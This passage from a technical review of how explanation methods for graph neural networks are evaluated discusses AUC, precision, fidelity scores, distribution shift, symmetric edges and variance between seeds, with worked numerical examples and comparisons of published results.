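The problem grows as the correct answer becomes a smaller part of the graph. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applies graph methods, including an adaptation of PGExplainer, to circuits, the small subnetworks that perform particular tasks inside language models. The median circuit contains 5.7% of the edges, and the paper reports that a method can have a high AUC but low precision and recall. The adapted PGExplainer reached an AUC of 0.920. If 57 of 1,000 edges are correct, and 75 wrong edges rank above all of them while the other 868 rank below, the AUC is also 0.920 (868/943), but precision at 57 is zero.

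The choice of score can change which explainer ranks higher in published comparisons. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports an AUC on BA-Shapes of 85.1% for GNNExplainer and 81.2% for CF-GNNExplainer, which looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction. The order reverses under top-k accuracy, with GNNExplainer at 71.8% and CF-GNNExplainer at 74.3%. The 95% intervals all extend less than one percentage point on either side, so variation between the repetitions used to compute them is unlikely to explain the reversal.

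*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) reports a similar reversal on BA-2motifs, scoring nodes instead of edges. GNNExplainer has a higher Jaccard score than Integrated Gradients (0.57 vs. 0.54) but a lower AUC (0.82 vs. 0.89). This is weaker evidence, because the Jaccard scores have standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12 over five seeds. Groß and colleagues treat Jaccard as the main score and report AUC for comparison with earlier work. Reporting both is sensible, because readers of an explanation usually see a short list of edges, and AUC is a poor measure of that list's accuracy.

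### More than one accepted answer

For graphs with several valid explanations, Agarwal and colleagues use graph explanation accuracy, which compares the explainer's selection $T$ with every accepted answer and keeps the best match:

$$\mathrm{GEA}=\max_{M\in\zeta}\ \frac{|T\cap M|}{|T\cup M|}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the set of accepted answers. For example, a molecule might have two separate benzene rings with six edges each, and an explainer might select exactly one of them. The Jaccard overlap is 6/12, or 0.50, if the benchmark accepts only the two rings together, and 1 if it accepts either ring.

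The score depends on which answers the dataset's makers put into $\zeta$. An explainer that selects both rings scores 0.50 if $\zeta$ lists the rings only separately, and 1 if it also lists the pair. Adding answers to $\zeta$ also raises a random explainer's score, so the random baseline needs the same $\zeta$.

AUC has the same difficulty, but its usual formula doesn't take a maximum. If an explainer ranks one ring first and the remaining edges at random, its AUC is 1.0 when only that ring counts as the motif and 0.75 when both rings do. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) adds adjusted mutual information for graphs with several motifs, which measures how well the explainer identifies the motifs as separate groups.

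### Counting choices that change the score

A benchmark can compute an AUC for each graph and average the results, or pool the edges of all graphs and compute a single AUC. Suppose an explainer scores two motif edges 0.9 and two other edges 0.7 in one graph, and scores two motif edges 0.5 and two other edges 0.2 in a second graph. Each graph has an AUC of 1, so the average is 1. When the edges are pooled, the motif edges at 0.5 rank below the other edges at 0.7, so only 12 of the 16 pairs of a motif edge and another edge are ordered correctly, and the AUC is 0.75.

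Pooling can also raise a score. If an explainer gives 0.9 to every edge in a graph with six motif edges and four others, and 0.1 to every edge in a graph with six motif edges and 44 others, the AUC is 0.5 in each graph but 0.71 in the pooled list. The explainer doesn't separate motif edges from other edges in either graph. The pooled AUC is higher only because the graph with the larger share of motif edges received the higher scores.

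A pooled AUC therefore also tests whether scores are comparable between graphs. This may put GNNExplainer at a disadvantage, because it optimises each mask separately. Luo and colleagues describe their evaluation as a binary classification of edges, which could mean pooling edges or averaging per graph. Averaging per graph is the better default, since an explanation concerns one prediction. Agarwal and colleagues average over test samples. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* ranks methods by their median AUC, but a median can stay high despite a few very bad cases. With AUCs of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.84.

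In node classification, a benchmark can score an explanation over the whole graph or only over the node's neighbourhood, the part of the graph that can affect the prediction. The *Supplementary Material* for PGExplainer describes extracting the neighbourhood before explaining the node, and DGL's GNNExplainer returns scores for the neighbourhood only. Anyone who wants a mask for the whole graph has to fill in the remaining edges, usually with zeros, and those edges then all count as correctly ranked.

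The invented graph could be a neighbourhood in Tree-Cycles, with six cycle edges and four tree edges. Luo and colleagues' copy of the dataset has 975 edges (stored as 1,950 directed edges), so 965 lie outside the neighbourhood. If those 965 are included and all score zero, the AUC rises from 0.83 to 5,810/5,814, or 0.999. Ranking the ten nearby edges at random would still give 0.998, and ranking all four tree edges above the cycle edges would give 0.996, so only the AUC inside the neighbourhood is informative here.

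Published AUCs for GNNExplainer on cycle nodes vary widely: 0.948 in Luo and colleagues' table, 0.71 in Himmelhuber and colleagues' and 0.509 in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*. Different networks and explainer settings may account for much of this variation, and different counting rules for some of it. These differences also make it risky to copy scores between papers. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists eight AUCs for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer that match Luo and colleagues' values to the third decimal, next to scores for its own method. If those values were copied, the comparison is fair only if both groups counted edges the same way.

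Graph libraries usually store each connection twice, once in each direction. If both entries have the same score, AUC doesn't change, but the top six entries cover only three connections. In the invented graph, those three are motif edges with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, so precision at 6 rises from 0.67 to 1.

The two entries can also have different scores, because GNNExplainer may learn a separate number for each direction. Suppose a motif edge gets 0.9 one way and 0.1 the other, and an edge outside the motif gets 0.6 both ways. Treating the entries separately gives an AUC of 0.5. Adding the two directions gives 1.0 for the motif edge and 1.2 for the edge outside it, so the AUC is 0. Keeping the larger value for each edge gives an AUC of 1. The benchmark should merge the directions by a stated rule before it selects or compares edges.

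In BA-2motifs both classes have a motif, so a paper can report scores for the houses, the cycles or both. If an explainer has an AUC of 0.95 on houses and 0.60 on cycles, the paper could report 0.95 for houses alone or 0.78 as the average of both classes.

Himmelhuber and colleagues object to setting $k$, the number of edges in the list, to the known size of the motif, because this gives the explainer information that nobody has on real data. When they extended the list from six to 20 edges, the share of the motif it contained rose from 0.65 to 0.98 for top nodes and from 0.52 to 0.97 for cycle nodes. They propose searching for the best threshold on a test set, though the final score should be computed on different graphs.

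A fixed rule avoids the leak but lowers the highest possible score. Agarwal and colleagues keep the top 25% of nodes or edges. In a graph with 100 edges and a six-edge motif, a perfect ranking then has a Jaccard overlap of 6/25, or 0.24. Luo and colleagues drew the top ten edges for molecules, where an NO₂ group has two bonds of its own. If those two bonds were the whole answer, precision at 10 could not exceed 0.2. The motif size is a reasonable choice for $k$ for comparing rankings on synthetic graphs, provided every explainer gets the same $k$ and the paper doesn't present the result as performance on graphs with unknown answers.

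A threshold on the scores themselves makes precision and recall depend on the scale of the scores. PyTorch Geometric's scoring function, *torch_geometric.explain.metric.groundtruth_metrics*, uses a threshold of 0.5 by default. In the invented graph, five edges score above 0.5 and four of them are correct, so precision is 0.80. If every score were halved, no edge would pass and recall would be zero, although the ranking and the AUC would be unchanged.

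### Ties

The AUC formula above gives half a point for a tie. Groß and colleagues' formula gives none, so taken literally it assigns 0 instead of 0.5 to an explainer that scores every edge equally. The difference matters most for methods that return a selection without scores. If an explainer gave a 1 to the six highest-scoring edges of the invented graph and a 0 to the others, its AUC would be 14/24 (0.58) with half points and 8/24 (0.33) without them. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* leaves the AUC blank for PGM-Explainer because it provides no edge weights, which is safer than comparing 0.58 with another method's 0.83.

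When edges tie at the cutoff of a top-k list, the software has to choose which to include. If the motif edge that scored 0.4 had scored 0.5, it would tie with an outside edge for sixth place, and precision at 6 would be either 5/6 or 4/6, depending on which edge was included. If the software breaks ties by array position, the error can be systematic, because a generator that builds the base graph first may store all the motif edges last. Averaging over the possible choices gives 0.75 and removes this bias.

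### Symmetric edges

Xu, Tao and Tan (2026) show in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* that some ties between edge scores are unavoidable. Their example is 1,4-dinitrobenzene, a ring with two nitro (NO₂) groups on opposite sides. Swapping the groups is an automorphism, a relabelling that leaves the graph and its node features unchanged. Each message-passing layer adds up the same messages before and after the swap, so weakening an edge in one group changes the output exactly as much as weakening its counterpart in the other. The two edges therefore have equal gradients, and a gradient explainer has to give them the same score.

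A list of the top ten edges may have room for only one of two interchangeable nitro groups. Xu and colleagues examined 25 molecules with two such groups from the original, smaller MUTAG set, using a three-layer network. At $k=10$, Integrated Gradients gave the two groups equal total scores, but in 6 of the 25 molecules its list included exactly one of them. The count was also 6 for GNNExplainer and 3 for Saliency, a plain gradient method. In every case, swapping the selected edges for their counterparts left the network's output unchanged within a small tolerance. The 24% rate is imprecise (interval 11.5% to 43.4%), but the mechanism follows from the mathematics of message passing, so it doesn't depend on the sample.

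The order of the edge list can determine which group appears. When Xu and colleagues reordered the list, which leaves the graph itself unchanged, the reported edges changed in up to 10.6% of symmetric graphs, depending on the setup, and in none of the asymmetric ones. PyTorch's documentation doesn't guarantee which tied elements its top-k function returns, and the result may differ between a CPU and a GPU.

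Xu and colleagues found symmetry in 93.4% of the molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset, 44.0% of the Tree-Grid instances and 38.7% of the Tree-Cycles instances. They found none in BA-Shapes or in the house half of BA-2motifs, because the standard generator happens to attach the house by a node that its mirror symmetry would move, which breaks the symmetry. Attaching the house by the tip of its roof restores the symmetry.

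These ties often don't affect the accuracy score. If the ground truth includes both nitro groups, or accepts either, a list with the left group scores the same as a list with the right group. The score changes only if the dataset's makers marked one group and omitted the equivalent one, which would be a fault in the ground truth. But a chemist who reads the explanation may wrongly conclude that the network relied on one group and ignored the other.

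Xu and colleagues address this by reporting symmetric edges together. Their procedure finds the orbits, which are sets of edges that the graph's symmetries map onto one another. It ranks the orbits by mean score and adds whole orbits until the list has at least $k$ edges. On MUTAG this takes a median of 0.11 milliseconds per molecule and adds 0.43 edges on average. Because the lists now differ in length, precision should be calculated by dividing by the number of edges actually reported.

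Symmetry alone accounts for almost none of the disagreement between explainer seeds. Kosan and colleagues observed that GNNExplainer selects different edges when it runs again on the same network, which could happen if one run showed the left group and the next run the right one. Xu and colleagues tested for such swaps with six runs per instance. Among pairs of runs that reported different edges, only 0.4% differed by a swap. The test counts a pair only if a symmetry turns one whole selection into the other, so it misses swaps that occur together with other changes.

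Agreement between runs doesn't rule out an arbitrary choice either. Xu and colleagues took one set of symmetric scores and broke the ties in two ways. Breaking them by array order produced the same list in every run, so the Jaccard overlap between runs was 1. Choosing at random among the symmetric edges lowered the overlap to 0.80, although the alternative lists are equivalent to the network. They trained each network with a single seed, so these figures don't include the effect of retraining.

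## Checking the ranking with fidelity scores

AUC, precision and Jaccard all compare an explanation with the planted answer, which may not be what the network uses. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes plausibility, which is agreement with a human answer, from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the network does. Fidelity scores measure faithfulness by editing the graph and recording how the network's output changes. They need no ground truth, so they also work on real data. On synthetic data, they give a second ranking of the explainers to compare with the first.

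### Removing the explanation or keeping only the explanation

Let $p(G)$ be the probability that the network assigns to its predicted class on the full graph $G$, and let $S$ be the edges in the explanation. The two fidelity scores are

$$\mathrm{Fid}_+=p(G)-p(G\setminus S),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}_-=p(G)-p(S)$$

where $p(G\setminus S)$ is the probability of the same class without the explanation's edges, and $p(S)$ is its probability with only those edges. A high Fid₊ means that the network needed the selected edges, and a Fid₋ near zero means that those edges were enough. A benchmark averages both over its instances.

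Suppose a network predicts "house" with probability 0.95, and two explainers each select six edges.

| | Probability without the six edges | Probability with only the six edges | Fid₊ | Fid₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Explainer B | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.40 | −0.02 |

Explainer A does better on Fid₊ and explainer B on Fid₋. This can happen when the evidence is redundant. In a molecule with two benzene rings, an explainer that selects only one ring gets a good Fid₋ but a poor Fid₊. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fid₊ and 1 − Fid₋. This score is 0.75 for A and 0.57 for B.

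Another version replaces each probability with 1 if the network's label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If "house" is the correct label, A's Fid₊ becomes 1 because the prediction flips, while B's becomes 0 even though the probability fell by 0.40. Fid₊ can also be negative in this version. If the network misclassifies a graph and removing the explanation corrects the error, Fid₊ is −1 for that graph.

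Both scores depend heavily on the length of the list. An explainer that selects the whole graph gets a perfect Fid₋ of 0 without explaining anything, so explainers should be compared at equal lengths. Rathee and colleagues average over five lengths, from the top 1% to the top 50% of the mask.

Papers use the names of fidelity scores inconsistently. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* gives "sufficiency" as another name for Fid₊, but most papers use that word for the test that keeps only the explanation. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) first describes Fid₊ as the effect of removing important parts, then as how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction. A results table should therefore include the formula for each fidelity score.

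### Distribution shift

The main objection to fidelity is that the edited graphs are unlike anything in the training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani et al., 2023) gives the example of a mutagenic molecule whose correct explanation is an NO₂ group. The group has two bonds, while an average molecule in the dataset has about 31. Computing Fid₋ requires the network to classify a graph with only two edges, and its answer may be wrong even if NO₂ was the whole reason for the original prediction. Fid₊ has the opposite problem, since removing edges may lower the output by making the graph unusual, even if those edges didn't matter.

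In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) looked for this effect in a network trained on mutagenicity. The network's internal representations of explanations taken from toxic molecules were closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified these fragments as non-toxic.

Amara and colleagues also scored three artificial masks. Truth marks the ground-truth edges, Inverse marks all the others, and Random assigns random scores. Under a fidelity score that keeps only the explanation, Truth reached only about 0.5 out of 1 on every dataset with a known answer except Benzene. Random came first on BA-2motifs, and Inverse came first on a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs. The number of edges kept may account for part of the score's apparent failure, because the three baselines used full masks while the real explainers used only their top ten edges. A full Inverse mask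 keeps most of the graph, so it should preserve most predictions.

A cleaner test is to remove edges that should not matter. When Amara and colleagues removed edges outside the motif first, the network's accuracy fell on both a synthetic dataset and the mutagenicity data. After they trained the network further on graphs with missing edges, the same removals no longer lowered accuracy. The original drop therefore came mostly from the network's unfamiliarity with such graphs.

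### Robust fidelity

Zheng and colleagues' remedy is to remove only a random part of the edges at a time. For Fid₊, their method removes a fraction $\alpha_+$ of the explanation's edges, and for Fid₋ it removes a fraction $\alpha_-$ of the edges outside the explanation. It repeats the draw many times and averages:

$$\mathrm{RFid}_\pm=\mathbf 1[f(G)=y]-P\big(f(G_\pm)=y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network's predicted label, $y$ is the correct label and $G_\pm$ is a randomly thinned graph. When both fractions are 1, the formula gives ordinary fidelity.

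Suppose a house graph has 26 edges, six of them in the explanation, and $\alpha_+=0.5$ and $\alpha_-=0.1$. Each draw for RFid₊ removes three of the six explanation edges, and each draw for RFid₋ removes two of the other 20. If the network still predicts "house" in 35% of the RFid₊ draws and 95% of the RFid₋ draws, RFid₊ is 0.65 and RFid₋ is 0.05. Every graph in these draws keeps at least 23 edges, whereas ordinary Fid₋ would keep only the six in the explanation.

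The method leaves the network unchanged, which matters if the benchmark is meant to judge explanations of that particular network. But a network may predict poorly when even a few edges are missing, and half of a long explanation is still a large part of the graph. To address both weaknesses, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy of the network on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share $\beta$, and never remove more than that share during scoring. In a graph of 50 edges with $\beta=0.1$, they remove at most five edges, even if half of a 20-edge explanation would be ten.

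The F-Fidelity paper tested its score by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an explainer's output, so the correct order of the resulting versions was known. F-Fidelity recovered that order better than earlier scores did. The experiments used images, time series and text, so the evidence for graphs is indirect.

### GInX-Eval

Amara and colleagues go further and train the network on the edited graphs themselves. Their procedure has four steps.

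1. Rank the edges of every training and test graph by the explainer's scores.
2. Remove the top 10% from all of these graphs.
3. Fine-tune the trained network on the reduced training graphs, which means continuing its training from its current weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The GInX score is 1 minus this accuracy.

They repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on. A good explainer removes the informative edges first, so the GInX score should rise early. On BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset with houses in one class and grids in the other, the procedure worked as intended. Accuracy dropped sharply after 10% of the edges were removed under Truth, began to drop after 20% under Random, and did not drop under Inverse.

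They then compared 12 explainers on six datasets. Random removal took out more informative edges than GradCAM (a gradient-based version of CAM), Integrated Gradients, Occlusion (which hides parts of the input and records the effect), RCExplainer and PGExplainer. GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer did better, roughly matching random removal and Truth. The order was the opposite under ordinary fidelity, where the gradient methods and Occlusion beat GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer.

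Random did about as well as Truth, the correct answer, on every dataset except Benzene, so a result of "no better than random" is weak evidence that an explainer is bad. Amara and colleagues suggest that this happens because a random list usually includes a few motif edges, and losing a few can be as harmful as losing them all. Their discussion of PGExplainer and RCExplainer is also inconsistent, since a later passage describes both as performing well on the GInX score.

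Fine-tuning also changes what the benchmark measures. Suppose a network recognises the house in BA-2motifs, and an explainer correctly marks the house's edges. Once those edges are removed from the training graphs, the fine-tuned network could learn to classify graphs by the number of remaining edges, which may still differ between the classes. Its accuracy would stay high, so the explainer would get a poor GInX score despite having explained the original network correctly. The F-Fidelity paper also raises another way that removals can leak the label. If an explainer removes edges in one pattern for mutagenic molecules and in another for harmless ones, the pattern of missing edges reveals the class.

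GInX-Eval takes a moderate amount of time on small graphs. Fine-tuning a GIN on BA-2motifs took 24 seconds, so testing ten explainers at ten removal levels with five seeds would take a little over three hours. Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for validating other scores and ground truths, not for routine use.

### Two meanings of "removing an edge"

Even without retraining, a benchmark needs a definition of removal inside the network. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) compares two. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on it, such as the number of neighbours. Message suppression leaves the edge in the graph but sets its message to zero.

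Suppose a layer averages the messages 6, 6 and 3 from a node's three neighbours, and the benchmark removes the first two edges. Under structural deletion, the node has one neighbour left and the average is 3. Under message suppression, the layer still divides by three and the result is 1. A layer that sums the messages gives 3 either way, so the two definitions agree exactly for GIN, which uses a sum. They can differ for graph convolutional networks (GCN), which scale messages by node degree, and for GATv2, which uses learned attention weights that sum to 1 over a node's neighbours.

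Di Mauro and colleagues tested this on nine datasets, training networks with ten seeds at each of four depths. They removed up to half of the edges in the order the explainer ranked them, and measured the area under the curve as the output declined. Their main output was the logit, the class score before the network converts it to a probability. For GIN, the two definitions agreed to within rounding error.

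GNNExplainer's rankings were scored under both definitions for 11 usable combinations of dataset and network type (GCN or GATv2). In seven of them, the 95% interval for the difference in area, measured on the logit, excluded zero (with no correction for testing 11 combinations). The area was larger under message suppression in five of these seven and larger under structural deletion in two. The difference was 0.209 (interval 0.157 to 0.258) on Mutagenicity with GCN and −0.598 (−0.718 to −0.479) on Reddit-Binary, a dataset of online discussions. Because the difference changes sign, no constant correction would convert one kind of score into the other.

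The sign of the difference can also depend on whether it is measured on the logit or the probability. On BA-2motifs with GCN, the difference was 0.363 on the logit and −0.0285 on the probability. The signs can differ because a probability depends on the logits of all classes. If the logits for "house" and "cycle" fall from 4 and 0 to 1 and −3, the house logit drops by 3 but its probability stays at 0.98. If they instead change from 4 and 0 to 2 and 2, the house logit drops by only 2, but its probability falls to 0.50.

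These differences matter for a ranking of explainers if they favour one method over another. Di Mauro and colleagues built two versions of Integrated Gradients, one for each definition of removal. In nine of the 11 combinations, each version won under its own definition, so the choice of definition decided the winner. The same was true in all 11 when they removed both directions of each connection together. PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer masks messages after the network has normalised them, which matches message suppression. A benchmark that scores it by structural deletion therefore tests it on a different intervention from the one it optimised. Computing fidelity under both definitions is worthwhile when the target network is GCN or GATv2.

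### Two evaluation frameworks from 2026

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) uses no ground truth. Its main faithfulness score, Pertinence, compares removing edges one at a time in the explainer's order with removing them in random orders. The score is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output more. Effective Compactness is the number of removals needed to change the prediction, up to a limit of 100. The other two measures are running time and Stability, the similarity of repeated explanations of the same prediction by the same network.

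For edges in node classification, Pertinence averaged 0.87 for Integrated Gradients, 0.54 for GNNExplainer and 0.43 for GraphMask, which learns to switch off unneeded messages. GInX-Eval, which also doesn't use ground truth, ranked GNNExplainer above the gradient methods. The two evaluations used different tasks and datasets, and only GInX-Eval retrained the network, so the results don't show which of these differences caused the disagreement.

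Comparing with random orders partly controls for distribution shift, because both graphs have lost the same number of edges at each step. It doesn't control for which edges are missing, so an explainer that cuts a graph into pieces may still gain an advantage. Pertinence also counts ties as failures. If an explainer's order is better at four steps out of ten, tied at four and worse at two, it scores 0.4, below the nominal random level of 0.5. Counting each tie as half a success would give 0.6.

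*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* proposes ten metrics, called AIM. Two measure agreement with ground truth, five assess explanations of single predictions, and three assess the general patterns that some self-interpretable networks learn. The sufficiency score is how often the prediction stays the same on randomly sampled subgraphs that contain the explanation. The necessity score is how often the prediction changes on randomly sampled subgraphs that lack at least part of the explanation. Random sampling is meant to reduce distribution shift, as in robust fidelity. By the paper's count, 14 of 16 earlier works that measured sufficiency ignored this shift.

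AIM's published scores have a selection effect. Where no ground truth is available, the experiments use the explanation cut-off that maximises sufficiency plus necessity, then report those same two scores. A benchmark should set the cut-off on separate graphs.

### Whether fidelity and ground truth give the same ranking

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, report that a fidelity score ranked explainers in the same order as F1 against the ground truth. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of explanations whose removal changes the prediction and the share that preserve the prediction on their own. The rank correlation with F1 was 1.00 on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a filtered version of Mutagenicity. With plain edge accuracy in place of F1, Kendall's rank correlation fell to 0.66 on two of the three datasets, which corresponds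 to one swapped pair of explainers.

Each correlation rests on only four explainers, and CF², Tan and colleagues' own method, won each time. CF² optimises the same two quantities that the fidelity score measures, but this advantage doesn't explain the whole result, because the two rankings still agree on the order of the other three explainers on every dataset. Some gaps are tiny, though. On BA-Shapes, Gem, which trains a network to generate explanations, beat GNNExplainer by 56.45 to 55.91 on the fidelity score. Those scores come from one trained network, and retraining could easily reverse the order.

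Tan and colleagues' setup also favoured agreement between fidelity and ground-truth scores. They kept only molecules whose label matched the presence or absence of a benzene ring with an NO₂ group, and their network classified 98% of these correctly. If a network relies on the motif, removing it changes the prediction, and the two kinds of score should agree. In GInX-Eval's comparison, by contrast, the rankings by fidelity and by AUC generally didn't match. Tan and colleagues' result therefore doesn't justify using fidelity as a substitute for ground truth on a new dataset.

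When the rankings disagree, the ground-truth mask can help find the reason. The benchmark removes the motif from each graph and separately removes the same number of edges from outside the motif.

| Removing the motif changes the prediction | Removing other edges changes the prediction | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The network relies on the motif, and both kinds of score are informative. |
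| yes | yes | The network reacts to any missing edges, because of distribution shift or a rule such as edge count. |
| no | no | The network has redundant evidence or predicts this class by default. |
| no | yes | The network relies on something outside the motif. |

In the first case, any remaining disagreement between fidelity and AUC may come from the scores themselves. Fidelity depends only on the selected edges, so precision at the same list length is a fairer comparison than AUC. In the second case, robust fidelity can help separate distribution shift from a rule based on edge count. Until the two are separated, a fidelity ranking means little. In the last two cases, the ground truth is doubtful, and an explainer with low AUC but high fidelity may be better.

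When the two rankings disagree, high fidelity alone doesn't show which is right, because it can also reward unnecessary edges. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* gives this as one reason for relying on AUC to judge its method, which removes noisy edges from explanations. If the checks on the motif don't explain the disagreement, the paper should report both rankings and not name an overall winner.

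## Where differences between runs come from

Two published results for PGExplainer on BA-2motifs differ widely. Luo and colleagues reported a mean AUC of 0.926 with a standard deviation of 0.021, while Chen and colleagues reported 0.672 with a standard deviation of 0.326. Both groups did ten runs, but they repeated different parts of the experiment. A standard deviation reflects only the variation caused by what changed between runs, so readers need to know what changed.

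### Six sources of variation

The table lists the sources in the order in which they enter a benchmark.

| Source | Explainers affected |
|---|---|
| Graph generation | all, through the graphs and the network trained on them |
| Data split | all, through the network; PGExplainer also through the graphs its scorer trains on |
| Model seed | all that use the target network |
| Explainer seed | GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, but not gradient methods |
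| Choice of instances | all, through the average score; PGExplainer also through its training |
| Code and settings | all |

Graph generation causes differences between runs only if the benchmark generates new graphs. If researchers reuse one published copy, their results hold for that copy. In BA-Shapes, all the house motifs are attached to one random base graph, so generating a new base graph changes the surroundings of every explained node. Kosan and colleagues made smaller changes to real datasets, adding a few random edges to each graph and explaining it again. The explanations from GNNExplainer and CF², which optimise a separate mask for each graph, changed more than those from methods that learn one scorer for all graphs.

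The data split determines which graphs the network learns from, so it can change the learned rule even when the initial weights stay the same. In practice, one seed often sets both the split and the initial weights. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026), for example, uses five seeds in this way, so differences between its runs combine the two effects.

The model seed matters because training only optimises the network to predict the right labels on complete graphs. Two networks trained from different seeds can both classify every test graph correctly and still respond differently when an edge has a weight of 0.4. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer use those responses to optimise their masks. The networks' gradients can also differ. Only a control that ignores the network, such as personalized PageRank, gets the same score for every model seed.

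The explainer seed does not affect a gradient method, so ten runs on one network give a standard deviation of zero, even if the AUC would be very different on another network.

The choice of instances affects the average score, since some graphs are easier to explain than others. It also affects what PGExplainer learns, because PGExplainer is trained on those instances. In the *Supplementary Material* to their paper, Luo and colleagues report results for scorers trained on 1 to 30 instances. With more instances, the mean AUC rose and the standard deviation between runs fell. A paper that trains PGExplainer on a handful of graphs may therefore report a larger spread than one that uses hundreds, even with the same target network.

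Code and settings usually stay the same within a paper but change between papers. They can therefore shift all of a paper's runs in the same direction, and averaging over more seeds won't remove that shift.

### One network or ten

The two PGExplainer experiments differ in what they repeated and in how well their target networks performed. Both used the larger Mutagenicity dataset under the name MUTAG.

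| | Luo and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target networks per dataset | 1 | 10 |
| PGExplainer runs per network | 10 | 1 |
| Network test accuracy, BA-2motifs | 1.00 | 0.934 ± 0.049 |
| PGExplainer AUC, BA-2motifs | 0.926 ± 0.021 | 0.672 ± 0.326 |
| Network test accuracy, Mutagenicity | 0.87 | 0.771 ± 0.026 |
| PGExplainer AUC, Mutagenicity | 0.873 ± 0.013 | 0.533 ± 0.272 |

Luo and colleagues' standard deviations measure how much the AUC changes when PGExplainer is run again on the same network, and they are small on all six datasets. The scores not in the table were 0.963 ± 0.011 on BA-Shapes, 0.945 ± 0.019 on BA-Community (two linked BA-Shapes graphs), 0.987 ± 0.007 on Tree-Cycles and 0.907 ± 0.014 on Tree-Grid. This is good evidence that PGExplainer was stable on those six networks, but not that it would be stable on others.

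Chen and colleagues' standard deviation includes the effects of both the model seed and the explainer seed, because every run had its own network.

PGExplainer's ten runs had a mean AUC of 0.672 and a standard deviation of 0.326, so at least one run must have scored below chance, with motif edges mostly ranked below the others. If all ten AUCs had been 0.5 or higher, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.25. Six runs at 0.92 and four at 0.29, for example, would give almost exactly the published figures. In that case PGExplainer would have worked well on most networks and failed badly on the rest, and no run would have had an AUC near 0.67.

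For PGExplainer, the model seed alone could account for the gap between the two papers. Luo and colleagues' 0.926 is only 0.8 standard deviations above Chen and colleagues' mean, so an eleventh network from Chen and colleagues' experiment might easily have produced it. Luo and colleagues may have had a network on which PGExplainer works well, and they could not have found this out by repeating the explainer ten times on that network.

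GNNExplainer's scores suggest that something else differed too. Luo and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.742 for it on BA-2motifs, and Chen and colleagues later reported 0.515 ± 0.107. The earlier score is 2.1 standard deviations above the later mean, which would be unusual if it came from another network in the same experiment.

Part of the spread in AUC may come from poorly trained networks. Chen and colleagues' networks had a mean accuracy of only 0.923 even on the BA-2motifs training graphs, so some of them had not fully learned the task. A benchmark that rejected such networks might find less variation. The explainer settings also differ. Chen and colleagues report a weight decay for the explainer, which steadily shrinks its weights during training, while Luo and colleagues list none.

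PGExplainer's AUC of 0.533 on Mutagenicity could be low partly because the motif declared as the correct explanation is wrong for these networks. Chen and colleagues changed the weights of motif edges and other edges separately and found that the network's accuracy stayed high even when the motif edges were weak and the others strong. They take this as a sign that the network may rely on the rest of the molecule.

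PGExplainer's score on BA-2motifs also varied widely between runs when GIN replaced the graph convolutional network (GCN), at 0.756 ± 0.315. The spread depends on the dataset. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, the standard deviation was only 0.031 with GCN and 0.088 with GIN.

The spread between runs also depends on the explainer. Chen and colleagues tested five datasets with two architectures, and PGExplainer had a larger standard deviation than GNNExplainer in all ten combinations. On Benzene with GCN, for example, the standard deviation was 0.204 for PGExplainer and 0.029 for GNNExplainer. This fits how the methods work, because PGExplainer's single scorer can fail on all graphs together. But an explainer with a small spread can still be consistently inaccurate. GNNExplainer's AUC on BA-2motifs with GIN was 0.511 ± 0.005, which is close to chance.

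### Adding up the variances

With one explainer run per network, Chen and colleagues' design can't separate the two seeds. If the explainer seed had contributed a standard deviation of 0.021, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the model seed would account for

$$\sqrt{0.326^2-0.021^2}=0.325$$

which is nearly everything. But PGExplainer's own training may be much less stable on some networks than on the one Luo and colleagues used. More of the 0.326 would then belong to the explainer seed. To find out, somebody would have to train several networks and run the explainer several times on each.

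Suppose a benchmark trains $G$ networks and runs the explainer $E$ times on each. The score of one run is the overall mean, plus a deviation that belongs to the network, plus a deviation that belongs to the explainer run. All $E$ runs on a network share that network's deviation, so averaging over them doesn't reduce it. If the deviations are independent, the variance of the overall mean $\bar s$ is

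$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{G}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{explainer}}^2}{G\,E}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{instance}}^2}{N}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ is the standard deviation between networks, $\sigma_{\text{explainer}}$ is the standard deviation between explainer runs on the same network, $\sigma_{\text{instance}}$ is the standard deviation between graphs, and $N$ is the number of graphs explained in the benchmark. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error of the mean.

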